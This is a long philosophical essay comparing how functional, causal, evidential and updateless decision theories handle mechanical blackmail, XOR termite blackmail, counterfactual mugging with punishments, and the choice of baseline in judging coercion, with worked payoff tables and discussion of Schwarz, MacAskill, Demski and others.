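The second row is an example from Yudkowsky and Soares. Their agent refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and refusing will cost her $1,000,000. They add that she would pay if the chance of a mistake were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%. At 0.011% a refuser would lose only $110 on average, so she should still refuse.

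Which policy is better depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the blackmailer has time to consider just one person in fifty, both probabilities fall by the same factor and the better policy stays the same. But if she fails to recognise half of the payers, as in the fourth row, payers lose less on average, and refusing is better only if she threatens fewer than 0.05% of refusers.

An updateless agent should pay the blackmailer in the last row, who is as accurate as the usual predictor in Newcomb's problem. If she recognises payers and refusers equally well, refusing is better only if she is right more than 99.9% of the time, whereas paying Omega was better once its accuracy passed 50.5%. Refusing requires such high accuracy because it risks a large sum to save a small one, which is the reverse of the gamble in paying Omega. Updateless reasoning therefore doesn't lead to a general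 rule against giving in to blackmail.

The test also gives the highest price worth paying, which is D × r / p. If the blackmailer threatens every payer and 0.09% of refusers, this is $900. An updateless agent will refuse her if she asks for $1,000 and pay if she asks for $800. She gets the $800 only because she sometimes threatens refusers by mistake. If she never did, the agent's policy would be to refuse even a demand for one dollar.

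The two probabilities have to be the chances that the same person would face under each policy, which can be very different from the frequencies in a population. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a predictor in Newcomb's problem who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. He argues that FDT would tell you to take both boxes, because this predictor isn't running anything like your decision procedure. A blackmailer could similarly notice that Scots tend to pay, and threaten every Scot and nobody else. Overall, payers would be threatened far more often than refusers. But a Scot who refuses would be as likely to get a letter as a Scot who pays, so refusing would give a Scot no protection, and she should pay.

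Abram Demski, a decision theorist who replied to MacAskill in the comments, thinks such connections might be weak rather than absent. In his example, a tenth of Scots heard the same fairy tale as children, and it partly explains their choices. If you were one of them and chose differently, the others might have too, which could slightly affect what the predictor expects of Scots. An effect that slight would make no difference to someone who needs a ratio below one in a thousand.

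*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to another critic of FDT, points out that people constantly reveal information about the rules they follow, sometimes by announcing in a blog post that they give in to blackmail. A commenter there doubts that FDT can use this, because someone who reads your face is picking up signs correlated with your decision, which is very different from running your decision procedure.

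Even if we set that doubt aside, a blackmailer could hardly learn enough from faces and blog posts to threaten payers a thousand times as often as refusers. When the threatened harm is so much larger than the price, an updateless person who expects to meet only one ordinary blackmailer should usually pay. Refusing is easier to justify when the price is closer to the harm. If paying would be half as bad for you as the harm, refusing is better as long as the blackmailer threatens refusers less than half as often as payers. People also refuse real blackmailers to discourage the next one, which the test leaves out.

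### The threat has already arrived

Schwarz thinks you should pay however accurately the blackmailer predicts who would pay. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay her $1, once. Her predictions are extremely reliable but not perfect, so even a follower of FDT might be blackmailed. You are also certain that nothing similar will ever happen to you again, so refusing wouldn't discourage anyone. Schwarz finds it obvious that you should pay, and calls FDT's advice to refuse insane. He accepts that people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but he doesn't see how that could be relevant once you are being blackmailed.

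Schwarz's low price of $1 makes refusing look absurd, but it also makes FDT much less likely to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is better only when the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. Against a blackmailer who is right 99.99% of the time, a refuser would lose $100 on average and a payer about $1, so an FDT agent would pay, as Schwarz recommends. They disagree only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. Schwarz can stipulate that the blackmailer is that reliable, and then the objection stands.

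This reflects Schwarz's view, stated in the comments under his essay, that how you came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to what you should do in it. If you apply this to both problems, you keep your $100 when Omega asks for it and you pay the blackmailer. An updateless agent pays Omega, and refuses the blackmailer if the blackmailer predicts accurately enough. So each agent pays in one problem and refuses in the other, and neither needs a special rule about blackmail. An agent who treats what she has seen as settled takes the smaller of the two losses in front of her both times, while an updateless agent takes the larger because of what her policy gains her in other possible situations.

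In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion of Schwarz's essay, a commenter called dxu challenged his view that how you got into a situation is irrelevant, calling it extremely persuasive but wrong. In the story a blackmailer threatens "you", but dxu argued that this could be either the real you or a hypothetical version in someone's reasoning, and that if you would refuse, it is probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His answer seems right for the case he described, because a refuser whom a fallible blackmailer threatens by mistake is a real person about to lose a great deal.

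Another commenter told Schwarz that the situations in which FDT does worse are either impossible or less likely than those in which it does better. Schwarz agreed that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average than selfish people who follow CDT. But he prefers to judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however they arise. Under this test, receiving a letter counts as one problem for everybody, even though payers receive far more letters. The test assumes Schwarz's view that how people come to face a problem is irrelevant, just as comparing average wealth assumes that it matters. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the better one.

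MacAskill bases his objection to refusing on a general principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what situation you are in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. Someone who refuses after receiving the letter violates this principle, and so does someone who pays Omega after seeing tails.

MacAskill's own example, Bomb, is more extreme. You have to take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she has left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else or earn you a reputation. According to him, FDT recommends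 taking Left despite the bomb.

Bomb has the same structure as blackmail by a fallible predictor, with $100 as the price and death as the harm. People who would take Right almost always lose $100, while those who would take Left almost always lose nothing. Taking Left is the better policy unless dying is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

Demski replies that someone who sees the bomb and complains about this policy is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. Losing doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. But a gambler usually has nothing left to decide after losing, while the person in front of the boxes can still take Right and live. She is more like a gambler who has lost and could walk away without paying. Counterfactual mugging already raised the question of whether such a gambler should pay, so the comparison won't persuade anyone who would keep the $100.

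MacAskill also worries that judging acts by your earlier probabilities would make you ignore what you learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. He thinks that, by Demski's standard, you should still eat the avocado. Demski answers that the best policy was always to eat whichever you turned out to prefer, so you should eat the hummus. An updateless agent can use what she learns about sandwiches because nobody predicted her choice to decide what to offer her, whereas the blackmailer decided whether to send a letter by predicting how she would respond.

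### Whether you might be the prediction

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, argues that MacAskill is wrong to say that you take Left knowing you will burn. The predictor simulated you, and the simulation saw the same bomb and the same note, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to put no bomb in Left.

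The post compares this with waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should take the box, and asking whether you should take it if the coin landed tails makes no sense, because you can't tell how it landed. The post treats counterfactual mugging the same way, so it recommends paying an Omega that predicts by simulation.

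This argument can support either policy in mechanical blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer predicts you by simulating you with a letter in your hand, and you care about the real person's money. If you are sure you would refuse, you must be the simulation, since she never sends a real letter to a refuser. You should then refuse to keep the real person safe. But if you are sure you would pay, there will be one simulated letter and one real one, so you might think you are equally likely to be holding either. Refusing just this once would save the real person $1,000 if you are the simulation but cost an extra $999,000 if you are real, so you should pay.

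So payers and refusers both have a reason to go on as they are. To show that refusing is better, we have to treat the simulation and the real person as making one decision, so that either both pay or both refuse. The post does this, describing you as both of them at different times. But treating the two decisions as one is close to the central idea of FDT, and someone who rejects FDT can accept that she might be a simulation without accepting that.

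The argument also depends on how the predictor works. A commenter on the post asks about a predictor who carefully analysed your brain without simulating you. FDT would apparently still recommend Left, but you would have no particular reason to think you were a simulation. Another commenter says the right choice depends on what she predicted. If she predicted how you would react to the note, Bomb is a blackmail problem, and you should be someone who really would take Left on reading it. If she predicted what you would do without a note, the note gives you information her prediction didn't account for, and you can take Right.

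### Being a refuser and paying anyway

MacAskill suggests that we can keep much of what is attractive about FDT by judging acts and people separately. We can use CDT to ask both which act would have the best effects and what sort of person it would be best to be. He applies this to the prisoner's dilemma and says that similar things hold for blackmail. If others can tell what sort of person you are, it may be best to be someone who refuses to pay, even though paying would be the right act once a threat has arrived. He compares this with people who do more good by keeping their promises than by working out the consequences of each one.

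This explains why someone might want to be a refuser without thinking that refusing is rational. But she can't be a refuser and also pay when the letter arrives, because a person who would pay isn't a refuser. MacAskill accepts that, on his view, the best sort of person will sometimes do the wrong thing. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly says that CDT is about which act is most rational in one situation, while FDT is about which way of deciding is most rational across all of them. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what "rational" means, but the person holding the letter still has to decide whether to pay.

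Schwarz suggests changing what the person wants instead. A follower of CDT could be so proud that she would rather ruin herself and the blackmailer than submit. Refusing would then best satisfy her preferences even after the threat arrived, and a blackmailer who could predict this would leave her alone. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to other people.

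Pride would protect her from an accurate blackmailer, but unless it depended on the blackmailer's accuracy, it would also make her refuse when, by the ratio test, she should pay. It would give her no reason to pay Omega, because nobody chose to make the coin land tails and she would have no one to defy, so she would keep her $100.

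## XOR blackmail, where the sender did not cause the misfortune

Updateless agents refuse to pay in XOR blackmail, even though nobody arranged the misfortune. They pay Omega, who had no say in how the coin landed, and refuse an accurate blackmailer, who chose to make the threat. Those two cases might suggest that an agent should pay if nobody arranged its misfortune and refuse if somebody did, but XOR blackmail is a counterexample to the first half of that rule.

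Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, tell the story of a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites. If the rumour is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. A greedy and accurate predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether it is true, and also predicts whether the homeowner would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if one of these is true, and otherwise sends nothing:

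- The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", a programming term meaning that exactly one of two statements is true. Here the statements are "you will pay" and "you have termites". If you are the homeowner and receive this letter, should you pay?

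### What paying costs

Let q be the chance that you have termites, and assume that the predictor never makes mistakes.

| Policy | Termites (chance q) | No termites (chance 1 − q) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | q × $1,000,000 |

The termites cost both policies the same amount on average, so that term cancels and the payer is worse off by

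(1 − q) × $1,000

Compared with refusing, a policy of paying loses an average of $1,000 times the chance that there are no termites. That is $990 if the chance of termites is 1%, and $500 if it is 50%. If termites are certain, a payer never receives a letter, and the two policies do equally well. Paying is never the better policy, however much damage the termites would do.

The problem comes from Soares and Fallenstein, who called it Evidential Blackmail and used larger sums. Their agent is an AI system that trades on the stock market. It faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force out the head of a company it has invested in and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher who has read the agent's source code asks for $100 million under the same rule. The agent loses an average of $100.2 million, nearly all of it to the researcher, if its policy is to pay, and an average of $0.6 million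 if its policy is to refuse.

In mechanical blackmail, refusing was worthwhile because it made a threat less likely. Here, a payer receives the letter with probability 1 − q and a refuser with probability q. Refusing is still the better policy even if termites are more likely than not, when refusers get more letters than payers. The ratio test for blackmail would wrongly favor paying at q = 1% when the harm is 1,000 times the price, because the predictor writes to refusers about 1/99 as often as to payers, which is far too often to justify refusing under that test. The test assumes that people who receive no threat suffer no harm, but a payer who receives no letter from this predictor has termites.

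In *termite dilemma*, a page on LessWrong, Yudkowsky objects to calling the problem blackmail because it isn't what people normally mean by the word. The predictor in his version states in her letter that she didn't put the termites there. She looks for payers whose houses are sound and collects $1,000 from each. She has no use for most refusers, but she might write to a few who do have termites to seem more credible to the payers. Those refusers get a free warning about their houses.

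### Why EDT pays

An EDT agent who has received the letter asks how likely termites are given each act. The letter is true, so if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, and if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, and is glad to learn that she has no termites.

Defenders of EDT have two standard ways to stop an agent from managing the news, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither works here. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" relies on self-knowledge. In the smoking lesion problem, someone who has already noticed her urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, so EDT lets her smoke. But an EDT agent who knows herself perfectly still pays the termite predictor, because the letter connects termites to the payment itself, not to an urge behind it. Richard Jeffrey's "ratification" requires an agent to choose only an act that still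 looks best once she supposes she has decided on it. Paying passes this test, because an agent who is sure she will pay still expects termites if she refuses.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose she predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability a. Given the letter, the chance of termites is then

- q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)a] if you pay
- qa / [qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)] if you refuse

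Suppose the prior chance of termites is 1% and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Once an EDT agent gets the letter, her chance of having termites is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so paying $1,000 seems to save her almost $500,000 in expected damage. If the prior chance of termites is 50%, she pays any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. Her policy still does worse than refusing at every level of accuracy, because it costs her $1,000 whenever a letter comes and has no effect on whether she has termites.

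EDT would instead recommend refusing if the agent chose a policy before any letter could arrive. Payers and refusers have termites equally often, so a policy of refusing would not be evidence of termites, and it would save her $1,000 whenever the house was sound. She would pay up to (1 − q) × $1,000 to bind herself to refuse. The trouble therefore comes from combining EDT with updating on the letter, and an updateless agent who uses EDT to evaluate policies refuses.

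### Why CDT and FDT refuse

A CDT agent reasons that the termites are either in the house or not, and that sending money to the predictor won't change this. The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* expresses the difference from EDT by separating two probabilities. The chance of termites given that you pay is lower than the chance given that you refuse. But if we imagine intervening to make you pay or refuse, while leaving alone everything your act doesn't cause, the chance stays the same:

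P(termites | do(pay)) = P(termites | do(refuse)) = P(termites)

CDT uses the probabilities under intervention, so a CDT agent sees only a bill for $1,000.

An FDT agent also holds the chance of termites fixed, but she imagines the letter changing with her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking refusers who received the letter, and so have termites, what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent answers that she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000. For that to be true, the predictor would have to have made a mistake, and she never makes any. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter, but that she would have had termites anyway.

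Soares and Levinstein present the FDT agent's case as a dominance argument, meaning that refusing is better whether or not there are termites. They count the loss from paying with termites as $1,001,000. But with a perfect predictor, a payer with termites receives no letter and pays nothing, so the correct figure is $1,000,000, the same as for a refuser. Refusing is therefore better without termites and equally good with them, which is enough for their conclusion.

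CDT and FDT agree here because refusing the termite predictor, unlike paying Omega or refusing the mechanical blackmailer, doesn't require the agent to choose the larger loss in her current situation. Someone who thinks, as Schwarz does, that it doesn't matter how you came to be in a situation can refuse simply because keeping the $1,000 leaves her $1,000 better off whether or not the house has termites.

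### Can a payer defend herself?

Among people who receive the letter, every payer loses $1,000 and every refuser loses $1,000,000. A payer can ask why the refusers aren't rich. She can also argue that, to predict how well you will do by paying, you should look only at the worlds in which you pay. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept that this reasoning has some appeal in general and regard Newcomb's problem as a poor case against it.

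The argument for paying is much less appealing here, because the predictor chose who received the letter. It is as if a surveyor visited only payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones, then credited the payments with keeping termites away. Among everyone the predictor considered, payers and refusers have termites equally often, and payers have less money.

The objection to paying doesn't rest only on average wealth. Whatever the state of your house, being a payer never leaves you richer than being a refuser would. Average wealth on its own may not be a good test of a decision theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any pair of theories we can easily build cases where either one does better on average.

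*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) contains a subtler defence of paying. It is an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked. The correspondent agrees that the best policy at the start is never to pay, but argues that once a perfect predictor has sent the letter, paying while having termites would be a contradiction. It then seems that paying can make the house free of termites, and that the best choice after the letter is to pay.

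Soares replies by listing four possible worlds, with or without a letter and with or without termites. If you would pay, the only consistent worlds are "letter, no termites" and "no letter, termites". If you would refuse, they are "letter, termites" and "no letter, no termites". Your decision selects one of these pairs but doesn't affect how likely termites are. Being someone who pays the $1,000 only means that the letter comes when you have no termites instead of when you do.

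This also explains how refusing protects someone with a sound house. Before writing, the predictor has to imagine her reading the letter in that house. If she would refuse, the letter would be false, and an honest predictor can't send it. The correspondent is right that a decision can rule out the letter and termites occurring together, but he mistakenly thinks paying does this by removing the termites, when it actually stops the letter.

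The correspondent later suggests that someone who cares only about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned, "as per CDT". This is a reasonable argument against paying Omega, but it can't support paying in XOR blackmail, because someone following CDT would refuse there too.

Another possibility is that the predictor works by simulating you, so that you might be the simulation. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that this uncertainty makes the reasoning of decision theories "more updateless", because you have to choose without knowing your exact position in the story. Whether it would change an EDT agent's mind depends on what she takes the letter to show. Suppose that the predictor always simulates her reading the letter, and that she cares about the real homeowner's money:

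- She might take the letter to show only that somebody in her position is reading one. The simulation reads it whether or not there are termites, so the chance of termites stays at q whatever she does. Paying is no longer good news, and she refuses.
- She might instead give extra weight to possibilities that contain more readers. If she would pay, there is one reader when the house has termites and two when it doesn't, and the chance of termites is q / (2 − q). If she would refuse, the numbers are reversed and the chance is 2q / (1 + q). With q at 1%, these are about 0.5% and 2%. Paying still seems to save nearly $15,000, so she pays.

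Where the argument succeeds, it rescues EDT by making it refuse, and the payment is left without a defender.

To answer the objection that the strange predictor is at fault rather than EDT, Isaacs and Levinstein give a case with no predictor apart from the agent himself. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. He goes through two rounds in a cell, with his memory erased in between. In each round a light flashes. It is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red, and he knows that he will always choose the same way.

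John now sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he faces torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round and looking at a light he has already rigged, which would give him no information, or the first flash may have been green. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his probability of torture is then between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although his dollar only buys a less informative light. CDT and FDT recommend keeping it.

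They think XOR blackmail supports the same charge against EDT, but less strongly. They acknowledge that their own case is vulnerable to a dispute about evidence. On one view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, so paying wouldn't make torture seem any less likely. XOR blackmail doesn't depend on that dispute unless the predictor uses simulations, so the two cases together make a better argument than either alone.

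### Bad luck is not a reason to pay

Only EDT agents, then, have a good reason to pay the termite predictor. Their reason has nothing to do with the termites being bad luck, since they refuse to pay Omega even though the coin toss was bad luck too.

Paying the termite predictor does not make a good branch more likely, or raise the payoff in one as paying Omega does. The chance of termites stays at q, the loss with termites stays at $1,000,000, and the loss without them rises from $0 to $1,000. The fact that the sender did not cause the misfortune is therefore not enough to justify paying.

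One possible objection to using the case this way is that the termites are exogenous but the letter isn't, since the predictor decides when to send it by predicting your response. Perhaps you should refuse because the predictor engineered the request, and should pay when both the misfortune and the request are exogenous. We can test this by removing the prediction. Suppose a stranger tosses a coin to decide whether to write to you, and asks for $1,000 without offering to do anything about your termites. Now your policy affects neither the termites nor the letter. Paying still costs you $1,000 whenever he writes and gains you nothing. This time even an EDT agent refuses, because paying gives her no evidence about her house.

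Paying is worthwhile only if we add a reward. Suppose an honest predictor asks you for $1,000 whenever you have termites, and gives you $10,000 whenever you don't, provided she predicts that you would have paid if you did. The termites are still bad luck, and paying doesn't remove them. But if q is the chance of termites, a policy of paying now gains an average of (1 − q) × $10,000 and costs an average of q × $1,000, so it is better than refusing when q is below about 91%. This is counterfactual mugging with termites in place of tails, and an updateless agent pays for the sake of the $10,000 she would have received without termites.

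## A fair coin attached to a punishment

Adding a reward to the termites gave an updateless agent a reason to pay, and a punishment for refusing can do the same. Suppose a predictor as honest and accurate as Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she destroys $10,000 of your savings unless she predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so she asks you for the money.

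This invented case combines the coin from counterfactual mugging with a threat. Some published problems come close to it. Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail has no coin. It is mechanical blackmail with larger sums, in which a researcher demands $100 million from an AI system under threat of a computer virus that would cost the system at least $150 million. Leong's refined counterfactual prisoner's dilemma has a coin and a threat of damage, but Omega asks for money however the coin lands.

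### Once the game is running

| Coin | Probability | A payer gets | A refuser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Tails | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |

The payer's policy is worth −$50 and the refuser's is worth −$5,000, so paying is better by $4,950, as in Nesov's problem. The only difference from Nesov's table is that both payoffs on heads are $10,000 lower, which can't change which policy is better. An updateless agent pays in both games, while CDT and EDT agents keep their $100.

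*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that it calls equivalent to counterfactual mugging, although the player can only lose money. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one. If she hides every card, Bob can only say 50%, and she loses 25 cents each time.

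Hiding every card costs Alice 25 cents on average, while showing the low ones costs her 50 cents. Hiding a low card costs her 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents with a high card. According to LessWrong's page on counterfactual mugging, Garrabrant prefers this game to Nesov's because Omega can seem to be playing a trick on you, whereas Alice creates the problem herself by wanting to keep a secret.

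### The chance of being put into the game

These calculations assume that you are in the game whatever your policy is. But the predictor has to choose whom to play with, and she may prefer people she expects to pay. Suppose that people outside the game neither gain nor lose anything. If p and r are again the targeting probabilities for payers and refusers, a payer loses p × $50 on average and a refuser loses r × $5,000. By the ratio test for blackmail, refusing is better if

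r / p < $50 / $5,000 = 1%

If the predictor picks names at random from a phone book, p and r are equal and you should be a payer, however rarely she plays. If she plays with one payer in ten and one refuser in 10,000, a payer loses $5 on average and a refuser loses 50 cents, so you should be a refuser.

The same reasoning applies to Alice. She would do better to show her low cards if she could stay out of the game and lose nothing, and if the host were more than twice as likely to invite people who hide their low cards as people who show them.

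An ordinary blackmailer who demanded $100 and threatened $10,000 of damage would also have a threshold of 1%. The coin halves the average loss for both payers and refusers, so the ratio between their losses stays the same. A fair coin therefore doesn't make the game exogenous. If the predictor plays with every payer and no refusers, she has a one-half chance of asking a payer for $100 and no chance of asking a refuser. No forecast affects how the coin lands, but a forecast determines whether it is tossed for you.

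The 1% threshold assumes that the predictor makes two separate forecasts. She uses a rough one to choose her players and a perfect one, on heads, to decide whether to destroy their savings. If she used a single forecast for both, she would let refusers play only when she mistook them for payers, and the same mistake would lead her to spare their savings on heads. Refusers would lose nothing, so refusing would be better however often she made mistakes.

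### Rewards and punishments compared

Omega could also choose to play only with payers. The next table gives the value of each policy in both games, depending on who plays.

| | Everyone plays | Only payers play |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward on heads** | Payer $4,950, refuser $0: **pay** | Payer $4,950, refuser $0: **pay** |
| **Punishment on heads** | Payer −$50, refuser −$5,000: **pay** | Payer −$50, refuser $0: **refuse** |

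Paying is better in three of the four cells. It is worse only when the predictor threatens a punishment and plays with payers alone.

In the reward game, a refuser gets nothing on heads and loses nothing on tails, so it makes no difference to her whether Omega plays with refusers. A payer gains $4,950 on average, so if Omega seeks out payers, that is a further reason to be one. Omega would then be engineering the branch in which it asks you for $100, since it would bring you into the game because it expected you to pay. This doesn't harm you, because the risk of being asked for $100 comes with an equal chance of receiving $10,000.

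This doesn't depend on the particular sums. A refuser in the reward game does as well as someone outside it, so whenever paying is better than refusing, it is also better than not playing. In the punishment game, a payer can at best keep what she already had, so she would rather not play. A policy that keeps her out of the game can therefore be worth more to her than one that limits her losses inside it.

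In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Nesov suggested that you are facing blackmail if you wish the situation weren't happening. This test fits the table only if we apply it to your wishes before the toss, because once the coin has landed tails, if you pay in either game, you would be $100 richer if nobody had approached you.

A predictor could also combine a reward with a punishment. Suppose that on heads she gives payers $200 and destroys $9,800 of a refuser's savings. A payer gains $50 on average, so a payer should welcome the game and pay, even if the predictor plays only with payers. In that case a refuser never faces the threat, though it is nearly as large as before, and paying is the better policy as long as the reward is more than $100.

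### Before the toss or before the choice of players

When only payers play for the punishment, the advice you get depends on how far back you go to choose your policy.

| When you compare the policies | Payer | Refuser | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| In the game, before the toss | −$50 | −$5,000 | Pay |
| Before the predictor chooses her players | −$50 | $0 | Refuse |

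In Nesov's problem, we could defend paying by imagining that you knew the rules of Omega's game but not the result of the toss. That was enough because a refuser loses nothing by being in the game. Here the same reasoning leads to the wrong choice. Someone who imagines herself in the game before the toss treats her place in it as fixed, although she is there because her policy is to pay. An updateless agent has to evaluate her policy from a point before the predictor used any forecast about her.

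Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail shows what can happen when an agent's commitments don't take into account predictions based on its earlier code. A researcher obtains an AI system's original source code, and the system can then modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Refusing to pay would protect the system, but if it follows CDT, it assumes it can no longer affect a forecast based on its old code, so it won't commit to refusing. On some assumptions, it would pay $49 million to avoid making that commitment.

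In the punishment game, CDT and EDT agents do well when the predictor plays only with agents who would pay, because they would refuse on tails and so the predictor leaves them alone. Unlike in mechanical blackmail, they agree with the updateless agent, because refusing costs nothing once the coin has landed tails. An agent loses money if it chooses its policy as though the players had been selected but the coin had not yet been tossed.

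LessWrong's page describes a related distinction between "all-upside" updateless reasoning, which gives you a better result in your actual situation, and "mixed-upside" updateless reasoning, which benefits other people you might have been. Paying is mixed-upside in three cells of the table of rewards and punishments, since someone who sees tails and pays loses $100. Refusing in the fourth cell has no such cost, because a refuser never plays and so ends up as rich as a payer who sees heads and $100 richer than one who sees tails.

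### Withholding money and destroying it

A critic could object that the reward and the punishment are the same. In both games, if the coin lands heads, a payer ends up $10,000 richer than a refuser. Whether Omega withheld $10,000 from the refuser or destroyed it seems to depend only on the baseline, the situation we compare the outcome with. If we can choose the baseline as we like, it shouldn't determine whether you pay.

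The critic is right about games that everyone plays, where the advice is to pay in both. But when the predictor chooses her players, people outside the game also matter. They are as well off as a refuser who sees heads in the reward game, but $10,000 better off than one in the punishment game. This is a difference in how much money people have, so redescribing the games can't remove it. The baseline for the calculation is what would happen to you if nobody ran the game.

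Philosophers who write about coercion have proposed other baselines. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline. Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from a moral one, which is what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing today. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

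The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events was often too unstable to use as a baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is what would have happened without the proposer's contribution. This is close to what would happen if nobody ran the game.

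A small doubt about what happens to people outside the game can reverse the advice. Suppose that only payers play for the punishment, and that people outside the game lose an average of L. A payer loses an average of $50 and a refuser loses L, so refusing is better only if L is less than $50. So far we have assumed that L is zero. If people outside the game would also lose $10,000 whenever the coin landed heads, L would be $5,000, and you should be a payer because paying gets you into a game that protects your savings. If you aren't sure which is true, you should be a payer once you think there is more than a 1% chance that people outside lose their savings too.

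A predictor can also exploit a baseline that she created herself. Suppose she first steals $10,000 from everyone she expects to pay, and then plays Omega's reward game with them. If you start counting after the theft, a payer gains $4,950 on average. If you start before it, a payer loses $5,050 on average, while a refuser loses nothing. According to Kiener, the philosopher David Zimmerman similarly argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it keeps you from something better, as when someone offers you a badly paid job while preventing you from looking for work elsewhere.

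So the baseline should be your situation before anyone has acted on a forecast of what you would do. A comparison with what would happen if the predictor never made her proposal can miss harm, because she may already have made you worse off in preparation for it. The baseline also matters for Nozick's slave. If the owner would beat him every morning anyway, refusing doesn't prevent the beating, and obeying is the better policy as long as the task is less bad than being beaten. But if the owner beats only slaves he expects to obey in order to make it stop, a policy of refusing would prevent the beatings.

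A comment on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggests separating these cases by comparing what the other person does with what they would do if they didn't think you respond to incentives. An owner who beats slaves only to make them obey would have no reason to beat someone he thought didn't respond to incentives, while an owner who beats them out of habit would do it anyway.

People can accept the same facts and still disagree morally. Suppose Omega plays its reward game only with payers, and you believe it owed you the $10,000 from the start. By the moral baseline, Omega is threatening to withhold your own money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer thought that several baselines are useful for judging claims of coercion, and that the right one depends on what is at issue. The moral baseline could settle whether Omega has wronged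 you. But if Omega gives nothing to people outside the game, refusing won't get you the money, and paying is still worth $4,950 more on average. You could refuse because you hate giving in to someone who has wronged you, but you would have to hate it as much as losing another $9,900 each time you paid.

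## A predictor who wants the agent's money

Omega seems to have no use for your $100. It would have given away a hundred times as much if the coin had landed heads, and Nesov never mentions anything it hopes to gain. The mechanical blackmailer wants $1,000 and sets up the situation to get it. Perhaps you should pay Omega and refuse the blackmailer because only the blackmailer cares whether you pay.

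### Why indifference might matter

Game theory, the study of decisions that affect one another, uses the term "Nature" for a player that has no goals. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) defines it as a player with only one available strategy, so its choice is automatic. Every other player has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for that player. The weather is a typical Nature player. Hail may ruin a farmer's crop, but the farmer's willingness to pay to avoid it doesn't make it more likely.

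A predictor who wants money has a reason to seek out people who will pay. She also has a reason to exaggerate the reward for heads, because someone who sees tails can never check it. If she finds that people pay $100, she may ask the next person for $200. An indifferent predictor has no reason to do any of this, so we can more easily believe that it approaches everyone equally often and on the terms it describes.

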